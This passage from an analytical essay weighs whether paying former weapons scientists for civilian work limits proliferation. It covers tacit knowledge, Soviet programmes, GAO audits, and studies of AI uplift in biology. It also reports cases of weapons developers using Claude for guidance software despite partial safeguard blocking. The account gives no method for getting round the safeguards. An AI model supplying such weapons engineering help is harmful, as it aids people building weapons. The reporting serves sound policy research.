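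These dates do not show how long the scientists took to learn the missing skills, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test anything. Unlike those at Los Alamos, scientists in a later programme would know that a bomb is possible, and they could buy far better computers and machine tools. Civilian industry would also preserve some related skills, such as precision machining and the handling of explosives. Uninvention would therefore mean delay and uncertainty, which is roughly consistent with the word "qualified".

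There is better evidence that weapons skills decay. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether its weapon designers' judgement would survive once those who had seen a weapon through to a full test were gone. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported a loss of this kind in manufacturing. Officials wanted to refurbish an old warhead but no longer knew how to make one of its materials. They had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who had worked on it in the 1980s had retired or left. The government made the material again, but only after delays and extra cost.

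In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" it. If he is right, finding other work for experienced designers would have its full effect only after many years, and only if nobody trained their successors.

### A bomb design from the open literature

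In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California secretly began the Nth Country Experiment. A few young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources (National Security Archive, 2025). The organisers asked for a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield, but excluded engineering and fabrication to isolate the problem of design. The physicists could have laboratory staff carry out experiments, provided that these also relied only on published information and techniques.

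*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) credits the experiment's weapon design to D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden. After three "man-years" of work, they had a plutonium implosion weapon on paper. They later learned that the device, if built, would have had about the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The experiment's official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

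Livermore's own reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote in a critique that detailed calculations, using computer codes the young physicists did not have, disagreed with the team's results. According to the Nuclear Museum, censors have blacked out so much of the critique that the size of the disagreement is unclear. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, is more sceptical. Its author suspects, though he calls this only a hunch, that more experienced physicists with some knowledge of engineering and chemistry would have been a more serious prospect. He adds that the team did not build a bomb. A real programme would still have had to produce the plutonium, cast the explosives, machine the parts and assemble everything safely.

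The team in the experiment were trained physicists with salaries, a good library, and a weapons laboratory's staff to run tests for them. A small state might be able to provide all that, but most terrorist groups could not.

The Nth Country Experiment weakens part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's case. A plausible design for a basic bomb does not seem to require veteran designers, and did not in 1967. But the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had worked on far more advanced warheads, and the experiment left out the engineering that had occupied so many people at Los Alamos. Nobody built the device, so nobody knows how many more problems building it would have raised.

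Design is also a small part of building a weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives a list of what a country would need to become a nuclear power, and calls it incomplete. The list includes physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, sites to build and test a device, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Most of the people on that list have never designed a weapon, so a redirection programme that paid only the physicists would leave the others looking for work.

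### Skill and teamwork in biological weapons programmes

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both interviewed former weapons scientists. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), respectively, they concluded that biological weapons depend on experts no less than nuclear weapons do. One might expect biological weapons to depend on them less, because they need no reactors or enrichment plants and microbes reproduce by themselves.

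Both studied Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union planned to mass-produce an anthrax weapon in the 1980s. A military facility in Russia had already developed the weapon and sent its documentation. To make the process work at the new site, the Stepnogorsk staff still needed several years and the help of specialists who had already worked on the weapon. Written instructions had about as good a chance of working here as anywhere, since the same government owned both facilities and wanted the transfer to succeed.

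Vogel found a similar pattern in civilian science when she studied an American team that made a virus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. She found that the team depended on techniques its members had learned through long practice in the laboratory, and that newcomers struggled to reproduce them. Many commentators had treated the team's work as proof that anyone could do the same.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. In her account, the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is spread across a team, which makes progress when its members stay together and talk freely. Secrecy makes both harder. The Soviet programme divided its scientists into compartments, which protected the secret but stopped them from learning from one another. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the programme's offensive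 purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic on abuse of its models, cites his account and notes that most of the programme's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Redirection can be easier when knowledge is spread across a team, because a scientist who knew only one part of the process could not recreate the weapon alone in another country. Breaking up the team may therefore remove knowledge that no individual member had. But spreading knowledge this way also makes it harder to decide whom to pay, since the most important person might be a production engineer with no publications.

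The historical record has limits as evidence. Secret programmes suffer from bad management, political interference and shortages as well as missing skills, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to a delay. Successful programmes may also have stayed hidden. The Stepnogorsk staff were working before the internet, so their experience may be a poor guide to the present.

James Revill and Catherine Jefferson took up that last point in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), arguing that information technology erodes part of the barrier, though not all of it. Their argument depends on separating kinds of tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, describe three that researchers commonly use. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory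 and other bodily skill. Communal knowledge belongs to a group that has learned to work together. An online forum can spread the weak kind, because an expert will often answer a question that no manual covers. A video can show a hand movement that a text describes badly, though the viewer still has to practise. It is much less clear how a website could provide the communal knowledge of a team that has worked together for five years.

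### AI help with written tasks

An AI model works like an online forum that replies immediately, at any hour. Researchers measure how much this helps as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they would use. Most trials involve biology, and most test what people can write or work out on a computer.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies from 2023 to 2026, including two from 2024, one with 15 teams and another with 30 experts, in which AI made no significant difference. In a controlled trial of two later models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people with the models scored 2.53 and 1.70 times as high, respectively, as those without. The trials differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the trend.

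Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a larger study with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants either could use several leading AI models or had only the internet. The 47 with a science background each worked in one condition, while the ten without one alternated between the two. They tackled eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who used only the internet.

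The comparison with experts makes the novices look somewhat better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models also often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of uplift. On these tasks, the novices contributed little and sometimes lowered the score.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect for planning experiments. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols were feasible. But this tested only the instructions, and a novice may still fail to carry them out.

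The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial that compared novices planning with a new model, Beam, to novices planning with Kimi K3, an existing model with openly published weights. This comparison can show whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but not how much AI helps overall. The trial was small, covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

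These studies leave little doubt that AI can supply explicit knowledge and much of the judgement that experts could write down. A programme is therefore no longer held back much by lacking someone to read the literature and draft a plan.

### AI help in the laboratory

Laboratory trials have produced different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models without safety filters as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training and a set of goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The tasks modelled the stages of making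 a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

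The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate stages into one process.

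Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits Revill and Jefferson's point about information technology. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to do it in eight weeks, so some of what researchers call tacit knowledge is evidently not that hard to pick up.

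In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that faulty plans contributed to the low completion rates, which many readers had taken as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used them. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench among people with workable plans may have been as high as 41 per cent. The AI models had often given wrong advice on the planning, which was purely a computer problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

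Their reanalysis does not show that the others would have succeeded with better advice, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers. Still, part of the barrier in 2025 was the quality of the models, which are improving. Repeating the trial with current models would probably show more uplift, though nobody can say how much.

The other laboratory evidence is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless test molecule. The five who had an AI model tended to do better than the five who had only the internet, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who consulted the model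 more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and more motivated participants may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells.

### Weapons developers who used AI as their engineers

Unlike trials with volunteers, the accounts Anthropic published in September 2026 describe actual weapons developers, whom the company had found using its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Four cases involved software for conventional weapons, including a Russian group's drone swarm and a Chinese suite for planning attacks on air defences.

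The case most relevant to expertise is a group in northern Yemen with three rocket and missile programmes. Its members used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to develop guidance software. They ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role, as in a small team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

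In this case AI replaced some, but not all, of the people whom a redirection programme might otherwise have tried to keep away from weapons work. Anthropic says the developers in all four cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. How much the group gained is uncertain, since Anthropic saw only what passed through its own service and says it had a limited view of the wider programme. Banning the accounts will not undo all of the gain, because the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

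Anthropic's own tests show the same division between software and hardware. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote and improved flight software for a simulated drone. The best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80 per cent of attempts, but no model could reliably handle camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. Anthropic notes that engineers who can write such code have historically been scarce and expensive. It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, and acknowledges that simulation cannot replace tests on real hardware.

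*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026), published a month earlier in the online magazine War on the Rocks, had urged scepticism about AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, particularly the suggestion that anyone with a chatbot could become a bioterrorist. Arnold and Mauroni accept that the concern may be valid, but they argue that a demonstration of what is possible is weak evidence of what anyone is likely to do. They also argue that such scenarios draw attention from existing threats, such as Russia's use of the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. They want analysts to test the scenarios against threat assessments and records of real incidents.

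Anthropic's cases answer only a little of this question. The Yemeni case is a real incident, but the group was building conventional weapons. The five biological cases in the same report involve working scientists, some with state support, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. None involves a beginner who became dangerous with AI's help. The cases are better evidence that AI saves time for people who already have skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. That possibility matters more for redirection than the possibility of a beginner using a chatbot to commit bioterrorism, because a government with competent engineers in one field may now need fewer specialists from another.

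Arnold and Mauroni also point out that the US government has been closing offices and losing staff who understood these weapons. The people who judge whether a threat is realistic rely on experience too, and are as hard to replace as the people who build the weapons.

### The skills that still depend on people

The time a skill takes to learn is a better guide to its scarcity than whether it can be written down. Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio rank laboratory skills by learning time. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Carrying out a whole procedure in order, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to different equipment or a larger scale, or diagnosing a failure that no document describes, can take years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and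 that governments should not rely on inexperience for protection. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a similar argument that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

If they are right, redirection would do little to stop a small group attempting something simple. There are far too many people with basic laboratory training to redirect, and it takes only weeks to train another. Restriction could do more in such cases, for instance by controlling materials or filtering what AI models learn.

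For a state that wants a reliable weapon in quantity, the skills at the slow end of the ranking matter more. Stepnogorsk had to import these skills, and the American warhead factory lost them. They include making a process work on a new site and finding out why a test failed. Managing a large team over several years also belongs in this group, and no uplift trial has tested it. AI may well help with these skills too. The Yemeni group was already using Claude to investigate its failed test, and AISI found that the best models score almost 90 per cent higher than human experts on written questions about laboratory problems. But those questions describe the problem, which a person at the bench would first have to notice.

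Automation could change this in another way. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments, so the person making the request needs much less skill. People still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, and step in when some of the equipment failed. The laboratory handled only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. In a laboratory like this, the scarce expertise is that of the technicians who keep the machines running rather than that of the scientist who wants the result.

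The second premise therefore holds best for nuclear weapons and large biological programmes, where production and testing still depend on experienced teams. It holds less well for basic laboratory work and is failing fastest for software, including the guidance software of conventional weapons. Even where it holds, the people who matter most are often engineers, technicians and production managers, who are harder for a foreign funder to find than famous scientists.

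## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research

The largest attempt at redirection began after the Soviet Union collapsed, when foreign governments offered its weapons scientists money for civilian research. It is the best available test of the third premise, that weapons scientists will accept civilian work and leave weapons work. Tens of thousands accepted the civilian work, but it is much less clear how many left weapons work, partly because the biggest programme did not ask them to leave.

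### The fear of 1991

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes devoted to weapons of mass destruction. Officials who later ran the aid programmes estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked there when the country broke up, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). The range was very wide because nobody outside had a list of names, and it left out thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

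State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a 2004 lecture. Many weapons scientists lost much of their pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group would hire them. The fear had some basis. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He received no response, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

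### How a project worked

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The Russian parliament was feuding with President Yeltsin and refused to consider it, so the centre did not start work until March 1994, as Alessi and Lehman (1998) recount in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine founded a similar body, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), which began funding projects in 1995. Both centres gave grants to research teams, and a typical grant went through these steps:

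1. Scientists at an institute wrote a proposal that named the members of the team and described their specialities and experience.
2. Their own government approved the proposal and certified their weapons expertise.
3. The centre checked the paperwork and sent the proposal to the funding governments.
4. Each funder carried out its own review. In Washington, scientists from the national laboratories judged the quality of the research and whether enough of the team had worked on weapons. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments looked for anything that might help a weapons programme or conflict with American policy, such as an institute's links with Iran.
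5. The centre's governing board approved the funding.
6. The centre paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts, and its staff monitored the work.

Paying scientists directly kept the money away from tax collectors and institute directors. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Their institute could claim at most 10 per cent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating. According to Alessi and Lehman, the average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The projects included work on cancer drugs, reactor safety and cleaning up pollution.

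The programme appealed to scientists because it paid several times the local wage for research close to their own field, and they did not have to move or resign. But the host government had to give its approval, so it could decide which scientists the programme reached. A government may never put forward the scientists it most wants to keep on weapons work. GAO found that four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence had never submitted a proposal, which left the Americans without access to them at a time when Russia's plans for its biological weapons capability were unclear.

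Most grants also covered only part of a scientist's time. At Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre, about 50 ISTC projects supported some 1,200 scientists for roughly half their working hours, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for four and a half months or less, and some for only a few days. GAO noted that, under the project agreements, auditors could not track what these scientists did for the rest of the year.

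ISTC officials did not consider this a failure. They told the National Research Council that their goal had always been to reduce the risk of expertise spreading to other countries, not to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. By that standard, a physicist who spent half the year on reactor safety and the other half on Russian warheads was a success. The goal is defensible, since Russia already had nuclear weapons and North Korea did not. But it means the ISTC tested only the first half of the third premise, that weapons scientists would be willing to take civilian work.

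### The search for private-sector jobs

The US Energy Department aimed to create more permanent jobs. Its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994, brought together a former Soviet institute, an American national laboratory and, in later projects, an American company. The company had to match the government's contribution in cash, equipment or staff time. The department hoped the partners would develop a product that could support private-sector jobs after the grant ran out. Its Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, had a similar aim for the ten closed cities at the core of Russia's nuclear weapons complex, though it did not pay scientists directly. It was also supposed to help Russia shrink the complex.

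A full-time job in a private company is better evidence of redirection than a grant, because the person who takes it has usually left the weapons institute. Such jobs were also much harder to create. The National Research Council found that typical Soviet weapons scientists knew nothing about how a commercial organisation worked, and often assumed that customers should want whatever they had made. One exception was a researcher at the Institute of Radioengineering and Electronics who had started a company that made laser measuring instruments. He had more orders than he could accept and was opening a subsidiary in Germany.

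The table gives the reported scale of each programme. The ISTC's totals come from Gerber and Ball's *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2008), and the STCU's from Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). The figures for the Energy Department's programmes come from GAO's audits.

| Programme | What it offered | Reported scale |
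|---|---|---|
| ISTC | Research grants to teams | 2,578 projects, $785.2 million and 69,218 participants by December 2007 |
| STCU | Research grants to teams | Nearly 2,400 projects and over $470 million by January 2026 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | Joint research with American companies, meant to lead to jobs | Over 16,770 people paid and 2,790 jobs claimed by April 2007 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | Jobs in closed nuclear cities | About $16 million committed by December 2000 |

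The ISTC's total works out at about $11,000 per participant, including equipment and overheads. By the standards of defence spending, this was cheap.

### What reviewers and auditors found

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the ISTC after two years. Its committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that the centre had met its primary objective of offering weapons scientists other work, reaching about 12,500 people, but had been less successful at helping Russia move to a market economy. It found no evidence that grants had paid for military research. One scientist told the committee that, unlike many institutions in Russia, the ISTC was not corrupt.

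This verdict was fair but limited, because the objective was to provide opportunities, and a centre that awards grants does that almost by definition. The committee also relied heavily on conversations with people who were receiving grants or hoped to. It acknowledged that one or two years of support would not be enough to change a career permanently.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) was more critical of the Energy Department. It found that the department's IPP programme had spent $63.5 million by June 1998, of which only 37 per cent had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest had gone to the American national laboratories that ran and supervised the projects. The programme had employed weapons scientists on research but had not created lasting commercial jobs. Some recipients were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction, and some projects might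 have accidentally given Russia useful defence information.

Congress responded by barring the programme from paying anyone who was currently working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them, and anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction. As GAO later described the law, the ban on current weapons work did not mention nuclear weapons, although most of the programme's projects involved institutes that specialised in them. The programme could apparently still pay scientists who were designing nuclear weapons.

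The most detailed evidence is in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), which re-examined the same programme. The auditors chose 207 of its 929 projects and obtained or reconstructed payment records for 97 of them. Of the 6,453 people on those projects, 3,472 (54 per cent) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction on their payment forms. This group received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's own guidance required at least 60 per cent of each team to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The payment lists included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed.

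The 97 projects were not a random sample, and the forms relied on what people chose to declare, so some participants may have hidden a weapons background. When a separate audit found that 90 per cent of the participants on one biological project lacked weapons experience, staff at the American laboratory in charge insisted that the Russians were under orders not to discuss such experience. GAO was not persuaded, because the project's leader and other team members had been free to declare theirs on the forms. Officials could also overestimate weapons experience. One American official was confident that a project on microorganisms employed former biological weapons scientists, until its Russian leader told GAO's visitors that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The Energy Department cancelled the project that month.

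These errors got through a process with up to ten stages of review. The reviewers had very little information about the participants. The Russian government refused to provide scientists' résumés, and three officials at the American laboratories said Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds. Staff at the organisations that made the payments told GAO they relied on the institutes' word or did not check backgrounds at all, though the STCU interviewed a sample of participants each year. Teams also changed after approval. One $1 million project listed 27 people in its proposal but paid 152, and GAO found no sign in the files that anyone had reviewed the additional people.

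There was disagreement over paying younger scientists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that the programme should include scientists of any age, because older scientists can pass weapons expertise on to younger colleagues. This is reasonable if much of the expertise is tacit, since tacit expertise survives only through successors. But officials at ten of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, some of whom might otherwise have emigrated to the West. If those recruits stayed at a weapons institute after the project ended, the programme may have helped to supply the successors that Livermore officials worried about.

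GAO also tried to confirm the 2,790 jobs. The Energy Department had taken the figure from companies and institutes without checking it. Of these jobs, 898 were part-time, so the people in them might still have been working at weapons institutes. An official at one large American company said he had estimated his total by dividing what the company spent at the institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer. One Russian institute had reported 350 jobs, but its staff told the auditors that no more than 160 people had been employed there, most of them part-time. A project on thorium reactor fuel accounted for another 510 jobs. More than 400 of those had depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

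The Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's 11 recommendations but rejected the call to reassess whether the programme was still needed, pointing out that Russia's recovery had been uneven and that many institutes remained vulnerable. GAO's evidence showed that the department could not say how much of its reported success involved people with weapons experience, or whether they had moved to other work for good. It did not show that the programme had helped no dangerous scientists, and about 3,000 people on the 97 projects claimed weapons experience.

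### Why the programmes counted scientists instead of jobs

Sharon Weiner, who has long studied these programmes, explains many of the failures as ordinary bureaucratic behaviour. In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, she separates redirection, by which she means creating jobs outside the weapons complex, from "engagement", which means paying scientists for short research projects. Engagement made sense at first, because the scientists needed money immediately and companies take time to build. But the science centres and IPP went on measuring their progress by the number of scientists engaged for years, because it was easier and gave them bigger numbers to show a sceptical Congress. They could report tens of thousands of scientists engaged, while the number of jobs never exceeded a few thousand.

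According to Weiner, the way success was measured changed which scientists got the money. The older weapons specialists were the greatest proliferation risk because they had lost the most income and had few skills that were in demand in the new economy. Younger scientists were easier to work with and liked short collaborations, but expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex. A programme that counted participants could fill its projects with these younger scientists. If it had been required to create jobs, it would have needed to concentrate on the older specialists.

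Each department's usual way of working caused other problems. The State Department, used to diplomacy, concentrated on keeping the ISTC's funders in agreement rather than on finding the riskiest scientists. The Defense Department, which ran its own conversion projects, gave contracts to the lowest bidder, who often had no experience of Russia. Russian institutes that had been promised high technology ended up making cheap consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking the nuclear designers at Los Alamos to make nappies. The programmes also had no complete, shared list of the people and institutes they wanted to reach. When several programmes separately requested visits to the same secret sites, some Russians concluded that the real purpose was spying.

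Weiner also criticises GAO's auditors for investigating the Nuclear Cities Initiative twice in its first few years, before anyone could reasonably have expected results. The initiative relied on a few key projects, and when these failed its strategy lost support. It closed in September 2006, after its agreement with Russia had expired without renewal. GAO also found that some institutes in IPP worked on Iran's Bushehr power station. Weiner says critics misused this finding to claim, inaccurately, that the United States was funding an Iranian weapons programme.

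Her account explains persuasively why the records are so poor. But better management may not have produced many more jobs, because few Russian companies in the 1990s could afford to hire a former warhead designer.

### Did grants change what scientists were willing to do?

None of these reviews measured whether the money made scientists less likely to help a foreign weapons programme. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out by surveying scientists. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Ball and Gerber (2005) reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue state", meaning Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western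 grant and 25 per cent among those who had not.

Ball concluded in her lecture that "the programs work". The difference between scientists with and without grants is large, but selection bias may explain part of it. Grant recipients are rarely a random sample, and whatever sets them apart may also affect their answers. For example, a biologist with friends in Germany and good English is probably more likely to apply for a Western grant and less likely to want to live in North Korea, whether or not the application succeeds.

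Two details of the survey reduce this worry somewhat. All 20 institutes had received some ISTC money, so Ball and Gerber were largely comparing colleagues, and the gap cannot be due only to funders refusing to support institutes with Iranian connections. They also found that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to go, according to the abstract of a 2005 conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. If winning a grant were just a sign of success and contentment, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. The worry still applies to the biologist who already preferred the West.

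The respondents also had a reason to give reassuring answers. The interviewers told them the survey was meant to evaluate Western aid and promised confidentiality, but a recipient who hoped for another grant might still have hesitated to express interest in working in Iran. Even so, being willing to consider a job there is far from deciding to take one, and the job need not involve weapons.

A more serious limitation is that the survey covered only "open" institutes, which did civilian as well as military research, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Gerber and Ball later interviewed 600 scientists at closed biological institutes, but they had to let the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews, and they left the results out of their 2008 analysis. At the open institutes, the pollsters had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad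 or somewhere distant, and another 83 who no longer worked at the institutes. The survey therefore missed people who had already left, including any who had gone to work for the governments the pollsters asked about.

The economist Ina Ganguli avoided selection bias by studying another programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered scientists across the former Soviet Union $500 each, about a year's salary at the time. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) describes some who were earning as little as $7 a month. Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, so his foundation used a simple rule. It gave a grant to any applicant who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and met a few other conditions.

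A rule like this separates people who are otherwise very similar. Ganguli gives the example of two Moscow physicists of about the same age, who each published two articles in 1992 and one a few years earlier. A physicist whose earlier article appeared in 1988 qualified, but one whose earlier article appeared in 1987 did not. That one-year difference has almost nothing to do with talent, ambition or a wish to emigrate, so a large gap in what happened to the two groups afterwards is probably due to the grant. Not everyone who qualified applied, and Ganguli adjusted for this statistically.

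For scientists near the cut-off, the grant more than doubled their later publications and made them more likely to stay in science. In the published version (2017), Ganguli describes the effects as long-lasting. The $500 grant seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A further $1,000, which the best applicants could share among their research teams, seems to have made it easier for team leaders to move abroad, probably because it helped them keep up the work that foreign employers wanted to see.

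Ganguli's study is good evidence that a small payment can change what poor scientists do, which makes it more likely that the effect in Ball and Gerber's survey is real. But it doesn't show whether payments keep scientists out of weapons work. Soros supported basic researchers, mostly outside the military institutes, and those who emigrated usually went to the United States, Israel or Europe. Ganguli also counted people as staying in science if they kept publishing. A scientist who joined a secret weapons programme would probably have stopped publishing, and so would have looked the same in the data as one who had left science for an unrelated job.

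### An illustrative sum

Combining the survey with the 2007 audit gives a rough illustration, rather than an estimate, of the largest effect the grants might have had.

According to Ball and Gerber's figures, 25% of scientists without a Western grant would consider working in a rogue state, compared with 12% of those with one. If the grants caused the whole difference, they made 130 of every 1,000 recipients less willing to do so. Selection bias probably explains part of the difference, so the true number is probably lower.

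Only some of those people know how to make a weapon. In GAO's 97 projects, 46 per cent of participants claimed weapons experience. Ball and Gerber found that scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as others. Applying the same share to the 130 therefore gives about 60 experienced weapons scientists per 1,000 recipients.

At the ISTC's average of about $11,000 per participant, supporting 1,000 people costs a little over $11 million, or roughly $190,000 for each of the 60. If grants caused only half of the difference, that figure doubles to roughly $380,000.

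The calculation combines figures that do not match, since the survey covered all Western grants, the audit covered IPP, and the average cost comes from the ISTC. Still, it shows why the background checks mattered. Choosing teams made up entirely of people with weapons experience would have more than doubled the security benefit for the same money, even if the grants worked no better. The calculation also does not estimate how many of the 60 would actually have gone. If none would have, the money bought no security, but $11 million would have been a low price for stopping two if one of them knew how to produce anthrax in bulk.

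### Leaks that nobody can count

No one can prove that the programmes prevented leakage, because there are no figures for how many scientists passed on their knowledge or how many would have done so without the grants. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Pentagon adviser Andrew Weber said that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that no one knew how many had moved to countries of concern.

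Identifying a suspect may not establish whether a weapons scientist has leaked expertise. The Diplomat's *Spotting nuclear weapons scientists* (2011) discusses Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist suspected of helping Iran develop a nuclear weapon. He denied it and said that his work at a Russian institute of technical physics had not been connected to nuclear weapons.

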